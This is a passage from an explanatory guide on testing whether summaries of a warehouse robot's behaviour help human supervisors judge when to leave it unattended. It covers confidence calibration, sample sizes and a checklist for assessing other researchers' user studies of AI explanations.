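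| What the supervisors believe | 80% | €10 | €6 | €4 gained |
| What happens | 55% | €10 | €13.50 | €3.50 lost |

The supervisors think they will save the company €800 over the 200 hours, but they cost it €700. If the fault were more serious and a bad hour cost €1,000, even an 80% chance of a good hour would be far too low. The chance would have to be above 99% for the company to save money.

The averages don't show whether the company can use the supervisors' confidence to tell good judgements from bad. It can't if they are 80% sure about every hour. But they might instead be 95% sure about half the hours and right about 90% of those, and 65% sure about the other half and right about only 20%. The averages would still be 80% and 55%, yet the company could gain €7 an hour by leaving the robot unattended only when a supervisor is 95% sure. To distinguish the two cases, the company has to record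 confidence for every answer, not just once at the end.

The test also needs enough answers. If each of the 20 supervisors had judged only one hour and 11 had been right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%, which includes the 67% needed to break even. With 200 answers, the range is about 48% to 62%, or somewhat wider because the answers come from only 20 people.

A different style of explanation may not close the gap. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence matched their accuracy better on one dataset than on another, but found no evidence that the type of explanation made a substantial difference. Until a summary passes the test, the company should keep someone with the robot and tell supervisors how often readers of the current summary are wrong.

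### Judging someone else's study

A buyer or regulator will often have to rely on a test that someone else ran. Suh and colleagues found many weaknesses in the 128 papers that had tested explanations on people, and these suggest what to check:

- **Sample.** How many people took part, and how many did the researchers exclude? Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give a number. If each person answers one question, it takes about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% correct. Smaller studies can work if everyone tries both versions, as the 20 participants did in Boggess and colleagues' test of team summaries.
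- **Task.** Did people have to do something with a right answer, and does it resemble the decision you care about? Many of the papers asked little more than whether people thought the method was explainable.
- **Comparison group.** Was there a group with no explanation, and one with an empty explanation? Beating a rival explanation is weak evidence if the rival was full of grammatical errors or faulty logic, as Suh and colleagues sometimes found.
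- **Unseen situations.** Did the questions go beyond the examples in the explanation, and did they include the rare cases where a mistake is serious? Look for separate results on those cases.
- **Real users.** Were the participants like the people who will use the explanation? Many studies recruited students even though the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts. For the warehouse robot, a good result with online volunteers is a reason to repeat the test with a few dozen workers on the warehouse floor, before any of them has to rely on the summary.
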